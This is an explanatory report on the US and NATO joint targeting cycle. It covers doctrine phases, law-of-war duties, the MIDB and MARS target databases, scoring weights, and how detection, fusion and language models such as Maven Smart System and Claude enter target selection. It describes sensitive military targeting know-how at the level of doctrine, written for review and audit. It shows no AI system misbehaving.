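# The Joint Targeting Cycle: Where Models Enter and Where Humans Review

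## What the joint targeting cycle is

The joint targeting cycle is the six-phase procedure by which the armed forces of the United States and its allies decide what to strike, approve the strike, carry it out and assess the result. "Joint" means that several services, such as the army, navy and air force, work together under one commander. The fullest open description is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (JP 3-60), September 2018 edition. According to its preface, commanders must follow this doctrine unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. Departing from the cycle is therefore not unlawful in itself, though a reviewer can fairly ask the commander to explain why.

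The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a target as "an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary" and that the force is considering for engagement or other action. It may be a facility, an individual, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something virtual, such as a data system. Something can become a target well before anyone approves an attack on it, so a count of several hundred targets doesn't show how many strikes a commander authorised. A force can also engage a target without striking it, for example by jamming a radio or meeting a local leader.

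### The six phases

JP 3-60 gives the phases these names:

1. Commander's objectives, targeting guidance, and intent. The commander states what the operation is to achieve, which kinds of target come first and what forces may do to them. The staff also propose measures by which to judge success later.
2. Target development and prioritization. Analysts study the adversary's capabilities as systems, pick out the parts that matter and build a record on each candidate. Staff then check the candidates and rank those that pass.
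3. Capabilities analysis. Staff work out which weapons or other means could affect each target, and estimate the results, including harm to civilians.
4. Commander's decision and force assignment. Planners match the available forces to the targets, and the commander approves, rejects or amends the ranked list. Orders then go out to the units.
5. Mission planning and force execution. The units plan their missions in detail, confirm that the target is still valid, and strike or call the strike off.
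6. Combat assessment. Analysts judge what the strike did, to the target and to its surroundings, and recommend whether to attack again.

The phases repeat, and staff may work on steps from several of them at once, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against reading the numbering as a fixed sequence. For example, staff estimate civilian harm in phase 3, update the estimate in phase 4, and make a new one in phase 5 for a target that turns up late. A reviewer can therefore tell when a check took place only from a date on the record, not from the phase it belongs to. The date can matter because, under the doctrine, intelligence agencies should get another chance to raise concerns before the commander decides if considerable time has passed since a target cleared its checks.

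JP 3-60 includes a case from the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan in 2003. A US-led task force had already given a target priority for a lethal strike, and intelligence staff had used intercepted signals, human sources and imagery to establish a pattern in its behaviour. Radio broadcasts and posters told civilians to keep away from the area. On the night of 16 September, intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village. Staff used imagery to assess the risk to the surroundings, and the crew of an AC-130 gunship identified the target, received clearance and attacked. The damage assessment counted eight enemy dead. That same evening a drone found about 25 fighters leaving down a narrow valley, and staff used the sighting to plan further attacks. So the harm assessment, the clearance and the attack fell within one night, and what the drone saw afterwards fed the next round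 of planning. (The account is the military's own, adapted from a magazine for US artillery officers, and so is its verdict that the operation succeeded.)

### NATO's version and the American reservation

NATO also has a joint targeting cycle, set out in *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (AJP-3.9, 2021). The 2021 edition reorders the title of the first phase to "Commander's Intent, Objectives and Targeting Guidance". It also drops its references to vetting, on the ground that vetting is a national responsibility. In vetting, intelligence agencies check that a candidate target's record describes it accurately.

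The larger difference is in the definition of a target. Under NATO's definition, a target can be a person, a group, an object, a structure or a whole area, as long as forces have some means, lethal or not, of affecting it physically or psychologically. Changing people's attitudes or behaviour counts as such an effect. The definition does not require the target to perform a function for an adversary. The United States entered a formal reservation stating that it does not define a target so broadly and that it reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition targeting. Germany had the opposite objection. It read the new edition as limiting targets to an adversary's entities, and said it would keep to the previous edition, under which a target could come from any actor that the commander's plan addresses. Anyone reviewing a coalition strike therefore has to establish first which definition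 the staff used.

### Which edition is in force, and what the public cannot read

Publicly available documents do not show whether the 2018 edition of JP 3-60 still applies. The *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus*, issued in August 2026 by the US military's Joint Targeting School, lists JP 3-60 among its references without a date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart dated 25 March 2025, also omits the edition, but it includes JP 3-60 among the current publications whose web copies require a Common Access Card, the identity card of US defence personnel.

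The outline has probably not changed much since 2018, because the Joint Targeting School still teaches the phases under the names used then. The detailed instructions beneath it have been revised. In 2021 NATO cited edition C of both the US instruction on protected sites and the estimation of civilian harm and the US instruction on target development standards. The 2026 syllabus cites edition E of the first and edition D of the second. An outsider can therefore use the 2018 text to check whether a recent strike went through the right kinds of step, but cannot be sure of the exact standard that the staff had to meet at each one. The school's teaching material is also closed to outsiders, because it is classified up to SECRET and students need a clearance at that level to enrol.

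### Who takes part

The joint force commander leads the whole operation. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, this officer sets the objectives, is ultimately responsible for validating targets and approves the prioritised target list, which ranks targets for action. Validation checks that a candidate target meets the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and how forces may fight. The commander can delegate both validation and approval of the list. If expected civilian harm or political consequences pass set criteria, the target counts as "sensitive" and the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

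The targeting staff, whom the doctrine calls targeteers, do most of the daily work. They work in the headquarters and in its air, land, maritime and special operations components. Within the headquarters, the intelligence directorate (J-2) develops candidate targets, coordinates vetting and maintains the no-strike list of protected places and things. The operations directorate (J-3) manages the lists of validated targets and starts the referral of sensitive ones. A coordination board, usually under the deputy commander, the head of operations or a component commander, reviews the coming days' plans. Changes on the day of a strike normally go through the operations staff instead of the board.

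Intelligence analysts supply the facts that everyone else relies on. Many of them work outside the theatre, at bodies such as the Defense Intelligence Agency or the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery and maps. The doctrine allows a command to get their help with target records, harm estimates and damage assessment, so an analyst who makes a judgement may never meet the officer who acts on it.

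The legal adviser, called the staff judge advocate in the US military, checks that the selection of targets and the assignment of forces comply with the law. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that the adviser must be immediately available and that commanders at every level should consult one, but the commander makes the decision. When the United States rejected a NATO requirement for review by a gender adviser, it described its own practice as review by intelligence, operations and legal staff before validation. An auditor can therefore look for three signatures or their electronic equivalents.

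The officer with authority to engage gives the final permission to attack. NATO formally calls this power "target engagement authority". JP 3-60 does not tie it to a single post. For urgent targets, it recommends giving the authority to whichever command post has the best information and direct communications with the crews. Identifying who held the authority on a given day therefore requires the commander's guidance for that operation.

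### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Deliberate targeting covers planned strikes on targets that staff developed in advance. Dynamic targeting covers targets that staff found or confirmed too late for the planned schedule, usually within the current 24-hour period. The Joint Chiefs of Staff stress that the two differ in timing rather than in the kind of target. A missile launcher, for example, could fall under either one.

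Planned targets are either scheduled, with a set time of attack, or on-call, with a planned action but no set time because the force still has to locate them. Dynamic targeting covers unscheduled targets, which are on a list but were not due for attack in the current cycle, and unanticipated targets, which had not been listed. Unanticipated targets are most at risk of having a thin record, because staff have to develop them entirely in the time available. JP 3-60 requires the same general standards of diligence for dynamic strikes but accepts that staff might not describe such targets in the same detail beforehand. At a minimum, the intelligence must be sufficient to meet the operational and legal requirements for attacking. For the strike itself, JP 3-60 prescribes a shorter sequence of six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), which runs inside phase 5.

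### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The cycle uses software throughout, and nearly all the software the 2018 doctrine describes is for decision support. A decision-support system analyses data and makes recommendations, but a person decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The two differ in whether a person must still act between the software's output and the attack. Both may use the same technique. An image-recognition program could mark a vehicle on an analyst's screen or steer a munition to it.

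The Joint Chiefs of Staff class targeting automation as "decision support technology" and say it does not replace human thinking. They also describe how it can go wrong with a person still in charge. When a system pulls weather data directly from another machine, the user sees a figure but may not know the data's weaknesses or whether a weather specialist has reviewed it. The user may then make a risky decision based on inaccurate or outdated information. The same could happen with other kinds of data. Requiring a person's approval keeps a system in the decision-support category, but approval alone does not show that the person was able to notice an error.

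### The three legal duties

The law of war, also called the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law, applies to every phase of the cycle. JP 3-60 names five principles (military necessity, humanity, proportionality, distinction and honour) and covers precautions in attack under a separate heading. Most of the review of an individual strike concerns distinction, proportionality and precautions.

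Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose that protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school occupied by troops may meet both conditions but stop meeting them when the troops leave, so a record that was correct when an analyst wrote it can later support an unlawful attack.

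Governments disagree about which borderline objects contribute to military action. The Joint Chiefs of Staff include objects that sustain the enemy's war effort, but acknowledge that the treaty definitions do not contain those words. NATO says that in case of doubt, staff should presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The United States refused to accept that sentence in 2021 because it holds that customary law contains no such presumption.

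Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. The expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Both are forecasts, so a strike is judged by what the commander could expect beforehand. Civilians whom the enemy uses as human shields still count as civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting. The law sets no numerical limit on civilian casualties, and JP 3-60 accordingly says that casualty estimates alone will not determine whether a strike is authorised or referred upwards.

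Precautions are practical steps that reduce the danger to civilians: confirming that the target is a military objective, choosing weapons and methods with civilians in mind, and giving a warning before a bombardment unless the attack depends on surprise. This duty continues after the commander approves the attack. If it becomes apparent before the attack is complete that the target is no longer a lawful military objective, the force must cancel or suspend the attack.

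### Products, models and review points

The table follows the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 text. A review point is a step at which a named person can stop, change or return a proposed target. The models are the databases and calculation programs of that time, which are simpler than the AI tools now in use.

| Phase | Product | Kind of model or tool | Review point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commander's objectives, targeting guidance, and intent | Objectives, priorities, limits on action, measures of success | Database searches that match sets of targets to objectives | The commander approves the objectives and the measures |
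| 2. Target development and prioritization | Target records, lists of validated targets, draft ranked list | Models of how a target system works and how damage to one part affects others | Agencies vet a candidate if the commander asks; a board or similar body validates it |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Feasible options for each target, with estimates of effect and civilian harm | Models of weapon effects; standard method for estimating civilian harm | Staff drop options that lack legal authority; sensitive targets go to the Secretary of Defense or the President |
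| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | Approved prioritised target list, orders to units | Models of the chance that a weapon reaches its target | The commander or a delegate approves, rejects or amends the list |
| 5. Mission planning and force execution | Mission plans, engagement orders, the strike itself | Programs that combine sensor data; technical methods of recognising a target | Staff confirm identity and validity; the officer with authority to engage permits or refuses the attack |
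| 6. Combat assessment | Assessments of damage, weapon performance and civilian harm; advice on attacking again | Programs that read reports and update databases | The command that the assessment supports approves the reports |

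## From objectives to a target record

The first two phases of the cycle turn a commander's aims into a written record for each potential target. Later reviewers work largely from that record, so an early mistake can pass several review points before anyone has a reason to look for it.

### Objectives and measures

The joint force commander uses strategic guidance from the President and the Secretary of Defense to determine the purpose of the operation and the conditions that should hold at its end. Strategists, planners and intelligence analysts propose objectives together, and the commander approves them. In JP 3-60, the U.S. Department of Defense treats understanding this guidance as the first and most important activity in targeting, because it guides every later step. Objectives should be clear, measurable and achievable. For example, "stop flights from the northern airfields for thirty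 days" might meet these criteria, but "weaken the enemy" would not.

The commander's targeting guidance is more specific. It covers priorities, permitted actions, which targets count as time-sensitive, how forces are to identify a target, and whether anyone else may validate targets or approve the prioritised target list. An auditor checking whether an officer had authority to approve something should start with this document.

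The measures of success that the staff propose at this stage include measures of performance, which track whether the force did what it planned to do, and measures of effectiveness, which track whether the intended change followed. For example, crews might perform well by hitting every radar on a list, but the enemy's air defence might keep operating with radars that nobody had listed. Under the doctrine, measures should be relevant, observable, responsive and resourced, so somebody has to assign sensors and analysts to collect the evidence. It is important to write the measures early because a staff that writes them after the strikes can choose ones that the strikes have already met.

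Linking targets back to objectives and measures of effectiveness is also essential under the doctrine. A reviewer can therefore check any target by asking which objective it served. The commander may revise the guidance during planning or between stages of an operation, so the reviewer has to use the version in force on the day of the decision.

### The adversary as a set of systems

Once they have objectives, analysts begin target system analysis, which studies the adversary's capabilities as systems and divides each system into progressively smaller parts. A target system is a group of things that together perform a function, such as air defence. Its components are groups that each contribute to that function, such as airfields, early-warning radars, missile sites and communications. Each component contains individual targets, and the parts of a single target are called target elements.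 At an airfield, the elements include runways, fuel, munitions and maintenance areas.

Analysts do this sorting because, according to the Department of Defense, a target's real importance lies in its relationship to other targets in the system. Systems also depend on one another. An electric power network may run the railways that carry an army's supplies, and an analyst who studied only the railways would miss that dependence.

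Target system analysis describes how a system functions, and other checks determine whether attacking its components is lawful. JP 3-60 gives an insurgency as one example of a target system and lists the "active or passive support of the population" among its components. Such support does help an insurgency survive, but civilians who sympathise with one are still civilians. So a component's inclusion in the analysis doesn't show that it may lawfully be attacked.

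In a crisis the staff may shorten the analysis, but they still need enough intelligence to support vetting and to meet the operational and legal minimum for acting. If the joint force hands the work to other organisations, it is still responsible for ensuring that the product meets the commander's requirements, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016). That document is an earlier edition of the instruction that sets the detailed rules for this phase.

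### Criticality and vulnerability

Analysts compare possible targets by criticality and vulnerability. Criticality is how much a target contributes to its system and how important it is within that system. Vulnerability is how susceptible it is to damage, disruption or another intended effect. JP 3-60 divides criticality into four factors and vulnerability into six. The last column of the table below is an interpretation, since JP 3-60 doesn't sort the factors this way.

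| Factor | Concept | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality: value | Importance to the adversary and to the force's own objective | Judged |
| Criticality: depth | Time between disrupting the target and a measurable effect on the system's output | A time, usually estimated |
| Criticality: recuperation | Time and cost for the target to work again | A time and a cost, both estimated |
| Criticality: capacity | Current output and maximum output | Measured where production data exist |
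| Vulnerability: cushion | How much disruption the target can absorb and still function | Judged, after detailed study |
| Vulnerability: reserves | Stored resources that can replace a lost supply | Measured if the stocks are known |
| Vulnerability: dispersion | How widely targets or their elements are spread | Measured |
| Vulnerability: mobility | Time needed to move the function elsewhere | A time, usually estimated |
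| Vulnerability: countermeasures | Active and passive means of resisting the effect | Partly observed, partly judged |
| Vulnerability: physical characteristics | Size, construction, sturdiness and similar properties | Measured |

The doctrine uses the word "measure" for both capacity and value, but value depends more on judgment. Two analysts with the same production figures should get roughly the same answer for a plant's current output. They may well disagree about the plant's value, which can reflect political, psychological or cultural importance as well as military use. The Department of Defense gives the example of a leader's birthplace, which may matter much more psychologically than militarily. Even the time-based factors involve judgment, because they are forecasts about an adversary's factory, repair crews and suppliers.

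Depth can make a high-capacity target less valuable to attack. A plant far back in a supply chain may produce a great deal, but units in the field could go months before they feel its loss, which gives the adversary time to find a substitute. Recuperation also affects later decisions, because an analyst who can estimate how much function returns each day can estimate when the staff should consider another attack.

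To estimate cushion, an analyst has to find out how much of a plant's output goes to civilian use, since the adversary could divert that share to the military. The same finding shows how far civilians depend on the plant, so a reviewer of civilian harm should take note of it. If it appears in the target system analysis but not in the later estimate of harm, the staff had the information but did not carry it over.

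### What a network or scoring model adds

A network model represents a system as points and the links between them, and calculates how the failure of a point affects the whole. Its main advantage over a list is that it can account for substitutes. Suppose two pumping stations feed the same depot and either can carry the full load. The supply stops only if both are lost, so an analyst who scores the stations separately could rate each as unimportant and miss their combined importance. The Department of Defense also warns that deleting one seemingly isolated target may make an entire list ineffective.

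The model can only include links that analysts know about. If the depot has a third supply that nobody has found, the calculation will be precise but wrong, and the output will show no sign of the error.

A scoring model is simpler. It turns each factor into a number, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results. Neither kind of model finds new targets; detection software does that. Scoring adds consistency because every target goes through the same arithmetic, which a reviewer can repeat. It also makes the staff write down a preference that might otherwise have gone unstated. JP 3-60 lists the factors but gives no formula or weights.

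In this example, three unnamed targets each have a score from 1 to 5 on the four criticality factors. A higher score means a stronger reason to prioritize the target, so a 5 for depth means the effect would show quickly, and a 5 for recuperation means recovery would be slow.

| Target | Value | Depth | Recuperation | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

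We can apply three sets of weights to the same scores. The first gives each factor 25 per cent. The other two each give 40 per cent to one factor and 20 per cent to each of the rest.

| Weighting | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.00 | 3.25 | 3.50 | C, B, A |
| Value at 40% | 3.40 | 3.20 | 3.00 | A, B, C |
| Depth at 40% | 2.80 | 3.60 | 3.40 | B, C, A |

Each target comes first once, although no fact about them has changed. If the weight on value rises gradually while the other three weights share the remainder equally, all three targets tie when value reaches one third. Below that point the order is C, B, A, and above it the order is A, B, C. A small adjustment across one third, which an engineer might make without telling anyone, would reverse the list.

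The ranking also depends on the scores. With value weighted at 40 per cent, if a second analyst gives target A a 4 for value instead of a 5, A's total drops to 3.00 and B takes first place. Value is the factor that rests most on judgement, and under this weighting a one-point change in it affects the total most.

The choice of weights is therefore a decision about what the operation is for. A commander who needs results within a week has a reason to favour depth, while one who wants to keep a capability out of action for a year would favour recuperation. The best person to own the weights is therefore the commander, or the officer to whom the commander has delegated the prioritised target list. Leaving the software on equal weights is also a decision, since equal weights put C first. An auditor should ask who set the weights, when, and whether anyone changed them after seeing the ranking.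 The same questions apply to the scale, because somebody also had to decide how many days of repair separate a 3 from a 4.

The staff shouldn't include legal protection in the weighted total, where a high score on one factor makes up for a low score on another. No amount of military value makes a protected hospital a lawful target, so legal protection has to be a separate test that a candidate passes or fails.

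### The target folder and the three stages

Once analysts have identified a potential target, they nominate it for development and should open a target folder. JP 3-60 describes the folder as a set of web pages and links to target materials in central repositories. It holds the intelligence, operational, planning and legal information on one entity, and staff catalogue it under an identification code from an approved national database. If the linked material can change after the decision, a folder that an investigator opens a month after a strike may differ from the one the staff used. Only a dated copy or a log of changes would show what the folder contained when they used it.

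The entity then goes through three stages of development. At each stage, analysts must supply a minimum set of data before the entity can move on.

- Basic development identifies the entity and describes its function. An entity that meets the basic criteria goes on the list of nominations.
- Intermediate development fills out the description. When the record meets the standard for this stage, and the command's own quality control, the entity joins the candidate target list. It is still only a candidate, because nobody has validated it yet.
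- Advanced development takes the record to the level of detail needed for carrying out an attack, including precisely measured locations. JP 3-60 reserves the most demanding part of this work, the detailed matching of means to target, for targets that staff have nominated for action or placed on the prioritised list.

A target is fully developed when it has passed all three stages and the intelligence meets the operational and legal minimum. The required data differ by type of target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 standards have separate annexes for facilities, individuals, virtual targets, equipment and organisations, along with a sample checklist. If the command used a similar checklist, it is worth requesting because it should show which items the analysts had filled in and when.

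Completing the stages is better evidence that the staff followed the procedure than that the record's contents are true. An analyst can fill every required field with a description that is ten years out of date.

### The database behind the folder

Many of those descriptions come from the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs. It holds what the agency calls foundational military intelligence, which is information from all sources on foreign forces, facilities and infrastructure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Defense Intelligence* (2020) that MIDB connected to hundreds of other intelligence, planning and operations systems, including a set of targeting programs called the Joint Targeting Toolbox. One wrong entry can therefore appear in many systems, and a reviewer who checks it in two of them may think two separate sources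 confirm it.

MIDB is also the national database for all target lists and no-strike lists, according to a non-public targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 and described in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which carried reporting by Bloomberg. Because of that revision, staff probably no longer work from the 2018 wording of JP 3-60. Since both kinds of list are in one database, a single wrong description can affect both. If the entry for a school still describes a barracks, the building may be eligible for a target list and missing from the no-strike list.

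Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 standards, each controlled part of MIDB has a "responsible producer", an organisation whose approved experts validate the intelligence there. Only accounts with the right code can create, change or delete those records. Other authorised users can nominate a new record or request a change, which the responsible producer then reviews. Users with ordinary producer permissions can create their own records in other sections of MIDB, so an entry's presence in the database doesn't by itself show that an expert has validated it.

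These controls keep careless edits out of the validated records. They also slow corrections, because the analyst who notices an error may have to persuade another organisation to fix it. An auditor could look for change requests that nobody acted on.

### How entries go stale

An entry can go out of date without anyone making a mistake, because the site can change before a person updates the record. GAO found in 2020 that MIDB relied heavily on people to update records by hand and could not use machine learning or automation. Analysts have limited time and tend to spend it on countries where a war seems likely.

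Targeting data can be out of date when a war starts somewhere else. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that some targeting data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, and some intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update the system by hand. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies began updating several thousand outdated targets there. Updating the critical information alone took more than a year, even with new satellite imagery. Both accounts come from unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times article, but they fit GAO's description of a system that depends on manual work.

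Sometimes the correct information exists but doesn't reach the official targeting database. At least two systems in which analysts enter remarks on imagery have historically not been connected to it, according to people familiar with them. That gap reportedly mattered at Minab in Iran, where a US missile hit a school in February 2026, years after an analyst had remarked on changes at the site. The April 2026 doctrine acknowledges the wider problem, stating that "no single interoperable solution has emerged". ExecutiveGov's *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel Data* summarises remarks by Greg Ryckman, a DIA deputy director, who also described useful intelligence as stuck in disconnected systems.

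A reviewer needs to know when the newest image or report behind a target's description was made. The date of the record's last edit doesn't show this, because that edit may only have corrected a spelling.

### The replacement programme

In 2018, DIA began work on a successor to MIDB, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). According to GAO, MARS was meant to take in data automatically, follow forces as they move instead of storing static entries, and add sources that MIDB lacks, such as publicly available information. DIA planned five modules, covering infrastructure, military units, intelligence data for weapon systems, cyberspace, and space, with functions that include detecting anomalies. Future users also asked to see patterns of activity at facilities over time, to learn what is normal there. Such a feature could plausibly show that activity at a military site had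 begun to follow school hours.

GAO also reported risks, the most relevant of which comes from DIA's plan to let anyone in the defence intelligence community add or update records in MARS. The plan would remove the bottleneck of the responsible producers, but GAO found it unclear how DIA would check the quality of all those entries quickly enough. GAO also doubted that DIA could validate the automation in a way that analysts would understand, because the technology was immature. The technology has improved a great deal since GAO raised these concerns in 2020, but who may edit records is a policy question that better software doesn't settle.

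An early Joint Staff estimate put the cost of modernising just three targeting systems to take full advantage of MARS at $155 million.

In November 2023 DIA's director expected MARS to reach full capability in 2025, Breaking Defense (2023) reported. By October 2024 the date had slipped to 2026, according to Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024), and DIA was still waiting for approval to run MARS on the Pentagon's main secret-level network. Katherine Bukolt, who heads the programme office, told the military communications association AFCEA that MARS was on track for 2026, when analysts would be able to do all their work in it and DIA could retire MIDB.

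By late June 2026 that had not happened. Both databases were in use, the full move to MARS was years behind schedule, and the doctrine revised in April stated that authoritative targeting data still relied on MIDB. In August, LB.ua's *СЗРУ* (2026) gave a more favourable account. This Ukrainian news report, which relays a summary by Ukraine's foreign intelligence service of a DIA conference, describes MARS as a priority source on foreign weapons and military capabilities. The two accounts are compatible, since MARS could be the preferred source for general intelligence while targeting data stay in the older system. While both are running, anyone reviewing a strike has to find out which database supplied the target folder and whether a correction made in one had reached the other.

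## Models that propose targets

Analysts can open a folder on an entity only after it has been noticed. Since 2017, US forces have increasingly used software for this initial search, and Israel's military has its own tools for the same work. A model's output at this stage is only a proposal. It enters the cycle in phase 2 as a potential target, or at the "find" step of a dynamic strike, and it still needs a record and the checks that follow.

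Four kinds of model produce such proposals, and each tends to go wrong in its own way.

| Kind of model | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | Satellite and drone imagery | A box around an object, with a label and usually a confidence score | Misses objects in unfamiliar conditions; labels a lookalike |
| Data fusion | Several feeds, such as imagery, radar and intercepted signals | One entry on a map, or a list of suggested sites | Joins records that belong to different things; counts one source twice |
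| Scoring of people | Communications, contacts, phone and address histories | A number for how closely a person resembles known fighters | Flags a civilian whose habits or contacts resemble a fighter's |
| Language model | Reports, messages, other models' output and a user's question | A summary, an answer or a suggested course of action | States something that no report supports; drops a caveat |

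### Detecting objects in imagery

To build a detector, developers collect images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labeled them. The program learns which patterns go with which label. Given a new image, it returns boxes with labels and scores, and the software displays the boxes that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold means fewer missed vehicles and more false alarms, so whoever sets it decides which mistake will be more common.

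A model's label describes what an object looks like, not who owns it or what it is doing there. In late 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and a force of Marines held the first Scarlet Dragon exercise. An algorithm found a tank in commercial satellite images, and the data went to a Marine missile system. According to C4ISRNET, a defence trade publication, the tank was inflatable. That detection counts as a success in an exercise, but in a war it would mean that a decoy had worked.

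Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while the Pentagon's Maven software did so about 60 per cent of the time. In snow, the software's rate fell to 30 per cent, probably because its training images came largely from deserts. The 84 and 60 per cent figures are often cited in discussions of such detectors, including in a Kyiv Independent article on Maven in Ukraine.

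These numbers describe models that are more than two and a half years old, and the technology has moved quickly. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the system's performance has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no newer accuracy rate. The old comparison is also incomplete, because it covers how often each side recognised a tank but not how often each mistook something else for one. Without the second figure, a program that labelled every vehicle a tank would score 100 per cent.

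### Fusing several sources

A fusion program is designed to identify which records from different sensors refer to the same thing. It compares places, times and identifiers such as phone numbers, and merges the matches into one entry. This can save a lot of labour. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, said that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

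Agreement between sources adds confidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose each of two sources wrongly reports a launcher at 10 per cent of the sites that have none. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong at only 1 per cent of those sites. If the second source took its report from the first, both will be wrong at 10 per cent, even though the screen shows two confirmations. The system that US Central Command used in 2024 drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS, which cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Establishing which of those sources shared an origin would take substantial work.

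Fusion can also hide the age of the data. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a tool that the Israeli military used to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. The tool used mobile-phone locations and other surveillance data to colour 620 blocks on a map according to how many of their residents had left. Human Rights Watch also found data that the military had apparently put online by mistake, with population figures for the same 620 blocks that matched a ten-year-old census. The organisation couldn't confirm what the data were for, but they resembled press descriptions of the tool. If the tool used them, officers were looking at a live display based partly on a decade-old count.

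### Searching and summarising with language models

A language model takes in text and produces text. For intelligence work, software typically searches a store of reports for passages relevant to a question and has the model write an answer from them. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of detections from imagery models, find patterns over time, and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action.

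Some of these tasks are easier to check than others. An analyst can check a vehicle count against the image, but an image doesn't show intent, so the analyst has to go back to the reports and judge whether they support the interpretation.

A language model may write a fluent sentence that no report supports. It may also drop a detail from a sourced claim, as when "imagery from 2016 showed a barracks" becomes "the site is a barracks" and the date is lost. Readers can't detect either error from the wording, so they have to open the underlying report, which uses up some of the time the summary saved. When the input is another model's output, the summary also inherits that model's mistakes.

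### The Maven Smart System

US commands now run detection, fusion and language models through one platform. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to the troops. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, replaced it and has been the main contractor since. The 18th Airborne Corps then did much to make the software usable for soldiers. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) presents that work as a success in a department known for struggling to adopt commercial technology.

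Maven is a programme with several lines of work, including software that recognises targets automatically. The Maven Smart System is the Palantir-built platform that displays the results, though people often use the two names interchangeably. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the imagery models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions. The platform can also display detections from outside software. An incorrect detection on the screen may therefore be the fault of a supplier other than Palantir.

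In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of the platform, the user sees a map with live feeds, on which yellow boxes mark what the detectors have found. The user can select a detection and compare the available aircraft or weapons by time, distance and fuel. The software ranks these options, and the user can then order the strike and watch the result. Work from phases 2 to 6 of the cycle can thus be done in one program. Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that the Pentagon's AI chief said in September 2026 that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

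CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up decisions without reducing analytical rigour. But its evidence is about speed and staff numbers, and it cites no measurement of how often the proposed targets were correct.

Use of Maven Smart System has grown quickly, from more than 20,000 users in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget, and moved its oversight to the Chief Digital and AI Office. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for the platform and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. The Marine Corps widened its staff's access from 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and by late November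 the Coast Guard was also seeking the platform (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

Much of Maven's use has nothing to do with choosing targets. During the Iran war, technical staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 tools inside the platform in two weeks. One summarised diplomatic cables that might affect the command's access to bases and airspace. The command wanted a working prototype of each tool within 24 hours, and about half of the tools are still in use. These details come from one official's interview with DefenseScoop, which The Vanguard USA relays in *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. But if staff can build tools this quickly, an investigator learns very little from hearing that a unit "used Maven". The investigator also needs to know which tool and version the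 unit used, and whose model it ran on.

### Claude's part, and what replaced it

Palantir connects language models to Maven through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. One of the platform's tools answers questions about documents that users upload, another provides interactive assistants, and a third lets staff build their own functions without writing code. Until 2026, all three ran on Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and it announced a partnership with Palantir for that purpose in November 2024.

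The most specific public account of Claude's work comes from people who spoke to the BBC, as reported by TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* (2026). Analysts used Maven to review satellite images and drone recordings. The data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped to identify potential military targets, among other things. The technology also helped to prepare one-page reports for superiors. This goes well beyond searching an archive, but the sources are unnamed, and "helped to identify" could cover anything from sorting reports to suggesting a location. Reports also differ about the capture of Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro early in 2026. Lawfare mentions reported support from Maven's software, whereas CSIS refers only to Claude's use through an unspecified Palantir system.

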